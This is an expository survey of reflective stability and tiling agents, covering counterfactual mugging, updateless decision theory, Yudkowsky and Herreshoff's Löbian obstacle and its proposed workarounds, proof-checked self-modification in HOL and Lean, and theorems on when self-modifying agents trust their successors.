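Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem but agree about counterfactual mugging, a problem from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In the version that Demski and colleagues use, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads and, if so, gives the agent $100.

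Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that could choose its future behaviour in advance would make itself pay. But once the agent has seen heads, it knows that it won't get the $100. Paying now costs $10 and gains nothing, so it refuses. Its utility function is the same before and after the toss, but its probabilities have changed.

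In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the agent hears about the game only after the coin toss, so it can't sign a contract beforehand. An agent that expected such games could still rewrite itself to act on the probabilities it had before seeing the coin. Updateless decision theory has the agent use its earlier probabilities in this way for all decisions.

The best rewrite depends on the agent's prior over the games it will face, as well as on its utility function. One of Nesov's readers imagined a second being, No-mega, that rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the reward is $100, and the agent meets No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − *p*) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 100*p* dollars, so paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 0.31.

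### Whether the rewritten agent has the same goals

In both problems the agent keeps its utility function but wants to replace its decision rule. If having the same goal means ranking outcomes the same way, the rewritten agent has kept its goal.

Soares and Fallenstein use a broader notion, an agent's "optimization target", which they define as its preferences together with its method for working out what would happen if it took each action. Suppose a causal machine is about to play a game against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 diamonds if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets none. Before the copying, CDT recommends a rewrite that makes both machines cooperate. After the copying, it recommends against the same rewrite because it treats the other machine's choice as independent. The machine's preference for diamonds hasn't changed, but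 its optimization target has. By this standard, the machine loses its original target unless it rewrites itself before the copying.

The machine could also get the same result in Newcomb's problem by changing its utility function, as it did when it added a penalty for breaking its promise to Alice. If it subtracts 2 points for taking the transparent box, it will take only the opaque one while still using CDT. But suppose the transparent box holds 5 diamonds. A machine with the penalty still gains 3 points by taking it, so it takes both boxes, and the predictor leaves the opaque one empty. A machine with the new decision rule takes only the opaque box and gets 1,000 diamonds. Changing the rule is therefore different from changing the goal, even if both lead to the same choice in one problem.

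The distinction is less clear if an agent cares about its own decision rule. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent so proud of its reasoning that no reward could persuade it to reason differently. He calls this agent reflectively consistent, "but only trivially so". Changing its decision rule would itself lower its utility.

Counterfactual mugging is harder to classify. After the coin lands heads, the rewritten agent gives up $10 for the sake of a payment it knows it won't receive. It may still value only money it will actually have, but be using its old probabilities, or it may now also care about the self that would have existed if the coin had landed tails. Demski and colleagues suggest something like the second reading when they compare the updateless agent to a utilitarian whose population is its possible selves. An agent could pay the $10 under either reading, so whether its goal has changed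 depends on how it represents its goal and its probabilities.

### What "stable in some regard" leaves open

Arbital defines stability only in a particular respect. For example, a causal diamond machine that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor is stable in valuing diamonds but unstable in using CDT. Stability, like trust, also depends on which modifications are available. The five changes all leave the decision rule alone, so the machine will keep using CDT if they are its only options, but it will stop if it can also modify itself to take one box.

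Whether an agent is reflectively consistent also depends on the problems it expects to face. Yudkowsky argues that a causal agent has no reason to replace its decision rule if its outcomes depend only on actions it has actually taken, and not on what anyone predicts it will do, so CDT would be reflectively consistent in a world without predictors.

One usually cannot test a property on its own, because, as Demski and colleagues point out, any argument that a property tiles relies on other properties of the agent, which must also tile. For example, an agent that values diamonds has reason to pass this value on if it is a maximiser, but may not if it is a satisficer that already has enough diamonds.

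An agent that could edit its own evaluators, as Perrier imagines, could even alter what counts as being like its parent.

### Stability without merit

A reflectively stable agent may have a terrible goal. Yudkowsky compares Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, with a paperclip maximiser that would refuse to stop wanting paperclips. Both goals are stable, so neither agent will adopt the other's goal as it improves itself. An AI that misunderstands general relativity will probably correct the mistake as it becomes more capable, because the mistake makes it worse at getting what it wants. A paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to change its goal, because wanting paperclips doesn't make it worse at getting them.

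Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of priors and decision rules. The successor that CDT builds, with its arbitrary cut-off date, seems consistent, so designers can't count on it to correct itself. A sillier example is an agent that always takes the first option in alphabetical order. If someone offered this agent a list of decision theories, it would keep its rule because, as Yudkowsky jokes, no decision theory comes before "alphabetical".

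Instability can be an advantage, because an agent whose flawed decision rule is stable will keep the flaw. Yudkowsky imagines Abby, who chooses sensibly unless she has exactly four options, in which case she takes the alphabetically first. Offered a 50% chance of $1,000, a 90% chance of $10,000 or an 8% chance of $100, she picks the second, which is worth $9,000. If someone adds a 10% chance of $10, she picks the 8% chance of $100, which is worth $8. The bug doesn't affect how she compares decision algorithms, so she can see that a different one would be better and repair herself.

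### The verdict on the five changes

A maximiser and a satisficer can share the utility function *u* and still respond differently to the five offers. Here the satisficer again wants an expected 9 diamonds:

| Change | Maximiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faster planner | Approves if it expects more diamonds | Approves if it still expects at least 9 |
| 2. Rescaled utility | Indifferent | Approves if the threshold is rescaled too |
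| 3. Added requirement | Refuses if it would lose diamonds | Approves if it still expects at least 9 |
| 4. New physics | Depends on the translation of *u* | Depends on the translation of *u* |
| 5. Corrected target | Refuses if it would lose diamonds | Approves if it still expects at least 9 |

Replacing *u* with 2*u* + 3 is harmless for the maximiser, but the satisficer also has to raise its threshold from 9 to 21. If the successor kept the threshold at 9, it would settle for 3 diamonds, since 2 × 3 + 3 = 9.

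A causal maximiser will accept the added requirement if doing so persuades the carbon seller to trade with it. But if the seller already has a copy of the old code and is using it to predict whether the machine will become quiet, the machine treats the seller's decision as fixed and refuses the requirement. The seller foresees the refusal and keeps the carbon.

For the new physics, someone has to decide whether a successor that counts nuclei with six protons is like a parent that counted type-6 atoms. The definition of stability doesn't settle this, because it assumes that someone has already specified how the two must be alike. The corrected target doesn't raise this problem for the satisficer. It will let the designers change its goal to gems if it expects the gem-maker to leave 9 diamonds in the world, and it would accept a mistaken correction under the same condition.

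## Successors trusted by proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied an agent that takes an action, including building a successor, only after it has mathematically proved that the result will be acceptable. They found that the simplest agent of this kind can't approve of an exact copy of itself.

### The action criterion

The agent has a goal, G, which is a statement about the world, such as "there will be at least 1,000 diamonds". It also has a proof system, T, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T that b leads to G:

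T ⊢ b → G

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". If the agent finds no such proof for any action, it takes a harmless default action, such as switching itself off. G includes this case to keep the formulas short. For the diamond machine, G then means "there will be at least 1,000 diamonds, or the machine will have stopped harmlessly". The machine is a satisficer, since a plan for 1,000 diamonds passes the test just as well as a plan for a million.

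Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they think it suits source code. They expect that a self-improving system will use some form of formal logic when it needs to be very confident about what a future version of itself will do.

### Why approval requires trust

Suppose the diamond machine is considering an action b, which is to build a successor. The successor will follow the same criterion but use a proof system T′. The machine, or parent, has to reason as follows:

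1. To take action b, the parent needs a proof in T that b leads to G.
2. Once the successor exists, whether G comes true depends on the action x that the successor takes.
3. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor will take x only if T′ proves x → G.
4. To conclude that G will come true, the parent also needs to know that if T′ proves x → G, then x really does lead to G.

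The parent could avoid step 4 if it knew in advance which x the successor would choose, because it could then prove x → G for itself. But this is usually impossible if the successor is the better planner. The wiki entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for moves and had good reason to believe that it was trying to win. The Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that an agent must be able to trust a successor in this way, without predicting its exact actions. So the parent needs a statement that covers every action the successor might choose:

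for every x: if T′ ⊢ x → G, then x → G

Two other principles restrict how the parent can get this statement. The tiling principle is that an agent should be able to approve successors very similar to itself, because most self-modifications should leave most of the agent unchanged. This suggests T′ should be the same as T. The naturalistic principle is that the agent should treat its successors as part of the environment and judge building one by the same criterion as any other action. The parent therefore can't have a special rule that approves copies of itself without proof.

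Together, the three principles require T to prove that T's own theorems about the goal are true. Without the Vingean principle, the parent could check the successor's actions one by one. Without the tiling principle, it could give the successor a different proof system, and without the naturalistic principle, it could make an exception for successors.

The problem also affects an agent that has no interest in changing itself, because keeping its current program counts as choosing a successor. If it can't justify building a copy of itself, it can't use this argument to justify leaving itself running.

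### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about proof systems that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

By Löb's theorem, even a reliable system can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a proof system being unable to trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

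The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which means "if T proves ψ, then φ". Such a sentence can be written in the language of arithmetic using Gödel's methods. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves ψ, then T also proves that it proves ψ, because a computer can check proofs and T can describe the check.
2. But ψ means "if T proves ψ, then φ". So if T proves ψ, then T proves φ.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
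4. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combining the two, T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ".
5. That sentence is ψ, so T has proved ψ. By step 2, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that T never proves a contradiction. Löb's theorem then implies that a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

For the diamond machine, φ is "x leads to G". If T could prove that all its theorems of this form are true, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that every action leads to G, and the machine would approve of burning every diamond it had. In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, the same mistake produces a proof that the successor's default is the worst policy available to it. But if T can't prove that these theorems are true, the parent can't complete step 4, so it refuses to build even an exact copy of itself.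 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

The machine's designers might choose ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as its proof system because they believe that whatever ZFC proves is true. That belief is a reasonable ground for building the machine, but the machine can't use it to justify building another one like it, because ZFC can't prove that its own theorems are true.

### The procrastination paradox

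Giving the agent an extra axiom that says its successors' proofs are reliable can make it put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an informal example. An agent wants a certain button to be pressed, and it doesn't care when or by whom. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Because it trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case and that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

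An agent that relies on ZFC alone can't complete this argument, because it can't show that its later self's proof would be correct. It will press the button if that is its default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC avoids the paradox.

### Giving each successor a different proof system

The simplest way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker proof system than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same kind of axioms for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the axioms that step 4 requires. But after seven rewrites the agent uses plain ZFC and can't use the argument again. Each successor also loses some theorems. For example, T₁ proves that ZFC is consistent, but T₀ can't prove this if ZFC is consistent.

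Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for endless chains of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to them, they give two ways to construct such a chain without any agent's deductive power falling below a level set at the start.

One of the constructions uses descending soundness schemas, axioms that let each proof system in an endless sequence infer that a statement is true if the next system proves it. Such a sequence can rely on a condition that holds for every number but that the agents can't prove in general. For example, suppose we number all possible proofs in ZFC. System n contains the axioms of arithmetic and the soundness schema for system n + 1, unless proof number n derives a contradiction from ZFC, in which case system n contains only arithmetic.

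If ZFC is consistent, no proof derives a contradiction from it, so the chain never ends. The agents' designers probably believe that ZFC is consistent, but the agents can't prove it, and as far as they can tell the chain might end at some enormous number. They can keep trusting their successors only if they can't prove it. If all the systems could prove that ZFC is consistent, they could also prove that the chain was endless, and an argument like Gödel's would then show that they were all inconsistent.

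The trust can also be limited to certain kinds of statement. Fallenstein and Soares describe an endless sequence of systems, each of which trusts the next about statements of the form "for every time t, this condition holds up to t", where a computer could check the condition for any given t. One such condition is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world".

They can also express a comparison between two plans in this form if the agent discounts future rewards. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the most a plan can still earn after any number of steps is the sum of the remaining discount weights. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, however far ahead one checks each plan, A's total so far plus the most it could still earn is at least B's total so far. A computer can check each of these comparisons if it can calculate the rewards and weights exactly.

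### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same proof system. The system has a symbol, κ, for a natural number whose value it never specifies. Its special axioms say, for any statement φ that may mention κ:

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

An agent can trust a theorem from its own proof system if it replaces κ with κ − 1 in that theorem. Checking the values of κ in order shows that this doesn't lead to a contradiction. If κ is 0, the axioms hold trivially. If κ is 1, they mean that T's theorems hold when κ is 0, which the previous case establishes. The same reasoning extends to every larger value of κ.

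For example, suppose the diamond machine has to make 1,000 diamonds by day 30, and someone offers it a successor on day 10. Suppose also that each day's criterion requires a proof that the action leads to G if κ is at least the number of days left. The parent must then prove that building the successor leads to G if κ is at least 20. On day 11, the successor will act only on a proof that its action leads to G if κ is at least 19. When the parent replaces κ with κ − 1, this condition becomes "if κ − 1 is at least 19", which is the same as the "if κ is at least 20" that the parent needs. The successor can use the same argument the next day.

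An outsider who accepts that T's theorems hold for every value of κ can set κ to 20 and conclude that G will come true. The machine can't draw this conclusion, because it can't prove that κ is large enough. It also has to reduce κ by one whenever it relies on another agent's theorem, even if that agent has an identical proof system or is the machine's earlier self.

Goals without a deadline are harder. Suppose the successor will act only on a proof that someone will eventually press the button. The parent can then conclude only that if κ is greater than zero, someone will eventually press it. T doesn't rule out that κ is zero, so the parent can't justify leaving the button to its successor. This prevents endless procrastination, but the parent would also refuse to leave the button to a successor that would press it at once, unless the parent could prove directly that the successor would do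 so.

### Avoiding the theorem

Some researchers instead look for agents to which Löb's theorem does not apply. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that have true knowledge and good evidence for their beliefs but don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in their logic. This logic may describe people better than ordinary logic does, but it doesn't help an agent that requires a proof in a system like ZFC. For such a system, the assumptions of Löb's theorem are facts about arithmetic, so the agent's designers can't remove them.

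*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests replacing proofs with estimates that later arguments can overturn. If such an estimator finds an argument that an argument for X exists, that could be enough to change its estimate of X, and Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not prove that such agents would tile.

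*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes limiting what the successor may do. If the successor may only think and the original agent takes all the actions, the original agent needs to trust the successor only about particular conclusions, which is an easier problem. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

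### What the parent proves about the goal

If one of these methods works and the parent can trust its successor's proofs, the parent has a proof that building the successor will lead to G, but not a proof that the successor has the goal G.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate this with a "barnacle", an extra requirement B added to the goal G. The successor's goal is "G and B", so it acts only if it can prove that the result will satisfy both. Anything that satisfies both satisfies G, so the parent can prove that the successor's actions will lead to G, and it approves. B could be anything, so a diamond machine could approve a successor that also requires the diamonds to be made quietly, or the factory to be painted green. The successor may find fewer actions that it can prove acceptable and so fall back on the default more often, but the default also meets the parent's criterion.

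A later successor can't easily get rid of the barnacle B. An agent whose goal is "G and B" will build only agents that it can prove will lead to both, so it will refuse to return to G alone unless B would be satisfied anyway. It may, however, approve of an agent whose goal is "G and B and C". Agents can therefore add requirements to the goal but generally can't remove them. If enough requirements accumulate, each approved for valid reasons, a successor might be unable to prove any option acceptable except switching itself off.

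Like the satisficer with 9 diamonds in its vault, the parent can approve of a successor that doesn't value diamonds, such as one that wants only rubies but will provably make 1,000 diamonds as a by-product. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff intended their agents to approve of successors with similar goals. The criterion allows this, but it doesn't require the goals to be similar.

The version by Fallenstein and Soares, which uses expected utility, has the same gap. Their agent has a default policy and a suggester, an intelligent component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the action only if the proof is valid. To approve of a successor built the same way, the parent has to prove that adopting the successor's default would be at least as good as following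 its own, and it has to trust the successor's proofs. It can then conclude that the successor will do at least as well as the parent's default. If that default yields 1,000 diamonds and the current suggester usually finds ways to make 1,500, the parent could still approve of a successor that makes only 1,001.

### Why not copy the goal code exactly

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two reasons why a rule against changing the code that defines an agent's goal would not protect that goal, even if every successor had to contain an exact copy of the code. The rule would let the agent change anything else, and it would exclude the barnacle. It would also exclude 2*u* + 3, though that seems a minor drawback.

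One problem is that other parts of the program may start using the goal code differently. Suppose the diamond machine's goal code is a function that counts objects labelled "diamond". A new vision system might apply this label to cubic zirconia, or a new planner might minimise the function's value instead of maximising it. Either change could make the machine pursue something else without altering the goal code.

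The machine can also build unrestricted agents outside itself. A rule about its own goal code doesn't apply to a separate robot that it assembles. If the machine has no other reason to care about the robot's goals, it might build a fast, cheap robot that turns diamonds into graphite. Extending the rule to cover robots would still leave the machine free to hire a contractor or publish a design for someone else to build.

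The naturalistic principle deals with both problems by requiring the agent to consider the consequences of all its actions. A new vision system and a robot across the road both affect how many diamonds there will be, so the agent has to prove that both are acceptable. Restricting which parts of the code the agent may rewrite is less general, because the restriction must cover everything that affects what the goal code does.

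### Successors that can observe the world

The argument so far assumed the parent could prove everything relevant before building the successor. But a successor is often useful because it will learn something the parent doesn't know. Suppose one of two mines is open, and the successor must drive out to see which. The parent knows the successor will reason from what it sees, but can't tell in advance which observation it will use as a premise.

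Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prove a trust lemma for successors with sensors. If the successor derives a conclusion from its axioms and observations, the parent can treat the conclusion as true without knowing what the successor will observe. In the example, if the successor proves that driving to the mine it sees open will lead to G, the parent can rely on this without knowing which mine that will be. The sensors must be accurate, since a successor that reasons validly from a false report might send the truck to a closed mine.

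The lemma assumes that statements in the successor's language can be mapped to statements in the parent's, and that a special term refers to the actual world. Each agent considers many ways the world might be, and a phrase such as "the world where the north mine is open" may describe only a possibility. The special term always refers to the world the agents are in, so both can make claims about the same diamonds even if they have observed different things.

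The mapping assumes part of what one might hope to prove, namely that the two agents' goal specifications refer to the same thing. Suppose it translates the successor's word "diamond" as the parent's word "diamond", but the successor's detector responds to cubic zirconia. The lemma will still let the parent conclude that there will be diamonds. The proof can't reveal the error in the mapping because it uses the mapping as a premise.

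### From theory to software

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published much of the work that followed. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares argue that formal models should respect the Vingean principle, and that the usual framework of expected utility maximisation does not. They doubt that real agents would act entirely on proofs, but consider proof the best available formal model of how an agent reasons abstractly about its successor.

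In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a version of this kind of trust in HOL4, a proof assistant, which helps people write proofs and checks every step. Their example is an operating system that can replace itself with a new version but must never overwrite a certain file. One could require a proof that each new version is safe and check that it leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged. The designers would then have to establish only once that the proof checker is reliable. But if an update may also change the replacement mechanism, the system has to trust proofs about versions that will in turn trust other proofs, and the Löbian obstacle arises again.

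The solution for HOL resembles parametric polymorphism, with large infinite sets in place of κ. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations. Ordinary set theory, if consistent, can't prove that one exists. If one does exist, everything that HOL proves from its ordinary axioms is true. Each further level of trust requires another, larger cardinal.

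Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it receives a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested cardinals of this kind implies Safe(t, v). Inferring Safe(t, v) from the existence of this proof requires assuming t + 1 cardinals. But installing v is an update, so if v is safe for t updates, the original system is safe for t + 1. Assuming t + 1 cardinals thus shows that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates. This is the same form of guarantee that the system requires of v, so the argument works for any number of updates.

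The approach still assumes that there are enough cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists often use. An engineer could reasonably worry more about bugs in the operating system than about this assumption.

Fallenstein and Kumar automated the reasoning but left building a self-modifying system for future work. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), they met difficulties that the earlier theory had not made obvious, the most important of which came from polymorphism in HOL, a feature that lets one definition apply to many types. In a document hosted by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, a reviewer said that nobody seemed to have implemented a runnable proof checker inside HOL. A member of the project agreed with the reviewer's overview and said that "rough edges in HOL" had slowed the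 follow-on work.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), an invited paper for the Symposium on Logic in Computer Science, argues that this approach is becoming practical. Language models can now propose modifications together with proofs, and a small trusted program called a gate can check the proofs. The proposer doesn't need to be trusted, so it could be a person, a language model or a search procedure.

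In Amin's main example, the system is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Users can change how an interpreter applies functions only if they supply a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that the change is a conservative extension. The modified system must give the same result wherever the original gave one, but it may also handle new cases. For example, one change lets the interpreter treat a number as an instruction to multiply, so (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate accepts this change but rejects one that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6.

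The rules for admitting changes can also be modified, but only through another gate one level up. The Lean proof checker is independent of the tower, so the tower doesn't have to prove that the checker is reliable. Amin's open questions include the theory of repeated reflection and which systems and gates are incompatible in principle.

The operating system preserves a safety property and the tower preserves its old results, but neither is designed to preserve a goal. A designer who wanted to preserve a goal would first have to express it as something a proof could be about.

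### The five changes under a proof requirement

The table compares two diamond machines. One is proof-based, and its goal is at least 1,000 diamonds or a harmless stop. The other has its program behind a gate like Amin's. The comparison assumes that the proof-based machine has some way around the Löbian obstacle and that the gate protects the plans the original program would choose.

| Change | Proof-based machine | Gate that requires a conservative extension |
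|---|---|---|
| 1. Faster planner | Approves if it can prove that the new planner's actions lead to G | Admits it only if the old plans stay the same |
| 2. Rescaled utility | Approves if the threshold is rescaled too | Admits it, since the plans stay the same |
| 3. Added requirement | Approves | Refuses if any old plan was noisy |
| 4. New physics | Needs a mapping between the two languages | Admits new terms if the old plans stay the same |
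| 5. Corrected target | Refuses unless it can prove that G will still come true | Refuses if any old plan would change |

Without a way around the obstacle, the proof-based machine can't approve even a faster planner that keeps the old proof checker, unless it can prove directly what the planner will do. Yet a faster planner is the change one would most want it to accept. Amin's gate would refuse the new planner if it found a better mine than the old one did, because the plan would change. A designer could avoid this by having the gate protect the number of diamonds instead of the plans.

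As with the earlier satisficer, rescaling the utility is harmless only if the threshold changes with it, here from 1,000 to 2,003. Otherwise the parent would not build the successor.

For the new physics, the machine needs a mapping that translates "nucleus with six protons" as "type-6 atom", or something equivalent. Given this mapping, it can prove that the successor will make diamonds as the parent defines them, but it can't prove that the mapping is correct.

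The proof-based machine will approve the quiet successor even if staying quiet means half a million fewer diamonds, as long as 1,000 remain. It applies the same test to a successor with a corrected goal, refusing one that would make gems instead of diamonds, though it can approve one whose goal is 1,000 diamonds and also some gems. The designers can therefore add what they really wanted to the machine's goal, but they can't remove the diamonds they asked for by mistake.

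## Successors trusted by expected utility

An agent that maximises expected utility needs to establish less about its successor than one that acts only on proofs. It can leave its successor alone if it expects no available change to do better on average, even if the successor might fail. Demski and colleagues proved three theorems about when such an agent has no reason to modify itself.

Trust again means that an agent does not prefer to make any of a particular list of modifications to the later agent-moment. Indifference counts as trust, so the theorems only have to rule out a strict preference for self-modification.

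### Two versions of updateless decision theory

The agents in the theorems use updateless decision theory (UDT). Wei Dai (2009) proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where he asked readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code and a string of all its memories and sensory data. An ordinary agent that observes *o* picks the action *a* with the highest E(u | o, a). The original version of Dai's theory, UDT 1.0, LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, simply drops the observation from the condition:

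UDT 1.0: π*(o) = argmax over a of E(u | π*(o) = a)

Here π* is the agent's policy, and "argmax" means the option that makes the quantity largest. The agent uses its prior to calculate the utility it would expect if it responded to *o* with *a*, so it pays the $10 in counterfactual mugging even after the coin lands heads.

Dai noticed in 2010 that this version can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it that this is the second time and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

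Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it presses green on the other occasion. Then green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. It reasons the same way both times and gets $5. Green is better only if the agent thinks the chance that it presses green on the other occasion is above one third. The problem wouldn't arise if the agent weren't told which occasion it was, because both presses would be responses to the same observation and the agent would choose them together.

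Dai's solution was to choose the whole policy at once:

UDT 1.1: π* = argmax over π of E(u | π* = π)

This agent compares all four combinations of the two presses and picks green both times. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes it as an algorithm that does all its calculations before receiving any input. It finds the best rule for turning inputs into outputs, then only has to look up its answer. The disadvantage is the size of the search. With 20 possible observations and two actions for each, UDT 1.0 makes 20 separate choices between two actions, while UDT 1.1 has to compare 1,048,576 policies.

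### Self-modification as a forced entry

Demski and colleagues treat a policy as a table that lists one action for each observation, where an observation includes anything the agent remembers. A self-modifying action sets particular entries in the table. It always succeeds, and the change it makes can't depend on what the table contains.

Each self-modifying action also has a harmless double that looks the same from outside. If a robot can modify its circuits with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to. This makes it possible to describe any self-modifying policy by an "effective policy" that produces the same outward behaviour with no self-modification. Suppose the diamond machine can install a rule in the morning that makes it keep drilling when an alarm sounds:

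| Observation | Policy with the modification | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Install the rule | Pretend to install the rule |
| Alarm | Stop drilling | Keep drilling |

If a forced entry contains another self-modification, one repeats the replacement until no self-modifications are left. Under the model's assumptions, this always ends in a single answer, which excludes changes that undo each other in an endless loop.

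### Choosing the whole policy

Theorem 1 is that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. It requires one assumption, policy fairness, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, since an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying the same. A fair environment may punish an agent for walking east, because the agent can walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

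The proof uses the fact that any self-modifying policy has an effective policy that contains no self-modification. By fairness, the two have the same value, so some policy that never modifies itself does at least as well as the best self-modifying policy.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation. It later follows a table it has already filled in, so it has no future choices to trust. The theorem therefore avoids the Vingean problem of trusting a successor whose actions one can't predict. The setup is also unrealistic, because a capable agent would have to do new work when it meets a new situation.

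### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0 leaves its other choices open, so it can face the Vingean problem. But its failure to coordinate gives it a reason to modify itself. In the button game, suppose that on the first occasion the agent can also press green and force its second press to be green. It will choose this option because it is worth $10, compared with $4 for pressing red and $2 for pressing green without the modification.

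Theorem 2 excludes such cases by assuming policy coordination: if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, judged separately, also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. The button game violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but a single green press looks worse.

Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action at some point. By fairness, the agent's effective policy is worth exactly as much as its actual one. By coordination, the effective policy's action at that point must look at least as good as the self-modifying one. But the effective policy's action isn't a self-modification, which contradicts the supposition.

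This theorem also assumes most of what we would like to explain. The agent trusts its later choices because the theorem's premises include what Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's own decisions are good. The proof does not depend on how the agent makes those decisions.

### Trusting a choice before knowing what it is

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 but has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. It has five assumptions:

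- **Limited self-modification.** Each modification forces one entry, for a different observation, and the forced action isn't itself a modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Making a modification is worth the same as pretending to make it while already having the forced entry.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it always follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which actions this will produce.
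- **Action coordination.** For any two observations, the agent is certain that the action UDT 1.0 picks for one of them also belongs to the best pair of actions for both.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects at least as much from "I will take whichever action is best" as from the best specific action it could name.

Suppose that one morning the diamond machine considers forcing itself to drill shaft 7 at noon. The proof compares this with leaving the noon choice open:

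1. By fine-grained fairness, forcing shaft 7 is worth the same as pretending to do so and drilling shaft 7 anyway.
2. That can't be worth more than the best combination of a morning action without self-modification and a noon action.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best combination is worth no more than the best such morning action followed by "whichever noon action belongs to the best combination".
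4. By action coordination, this noon action is the one UDT 1.0 would pick at noon.
5. The machine already knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 at noon, so the condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of its best morning action with no self-modification.

This argument respects the Vingean principle better than the other two because the machine doesn't need to know which shaft it will choose. Step 3 is the weak point. Suppose the best specific plan is shaft 7, worth 100 diamonds, but the machine values "whichever shaft my formula picks at noon" at only 80 because it isn't sure what its calculation will produce. It would then expect to gain 20 diamonds by forcing shaft 7. The faith assumption excludes this by requiring the machine to value its unknown choice at least as highly as if it already knew the answer. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move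 will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

They also consider the limits on self-modification severe. They expect that future theorems can relax these limits, but perhaps not completely for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time.

### Uncertainty about unfinished calculations

The faith assumption is hard to justify because the machine is uncertain about something it could, in principle, calculate. Ordinary probability theory has no good way to represent this uncertainty, since it assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what an agent knows. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. For example, it might assign 10% to the claim that some distant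 digit of pi is 7, until someone calculates that digit.

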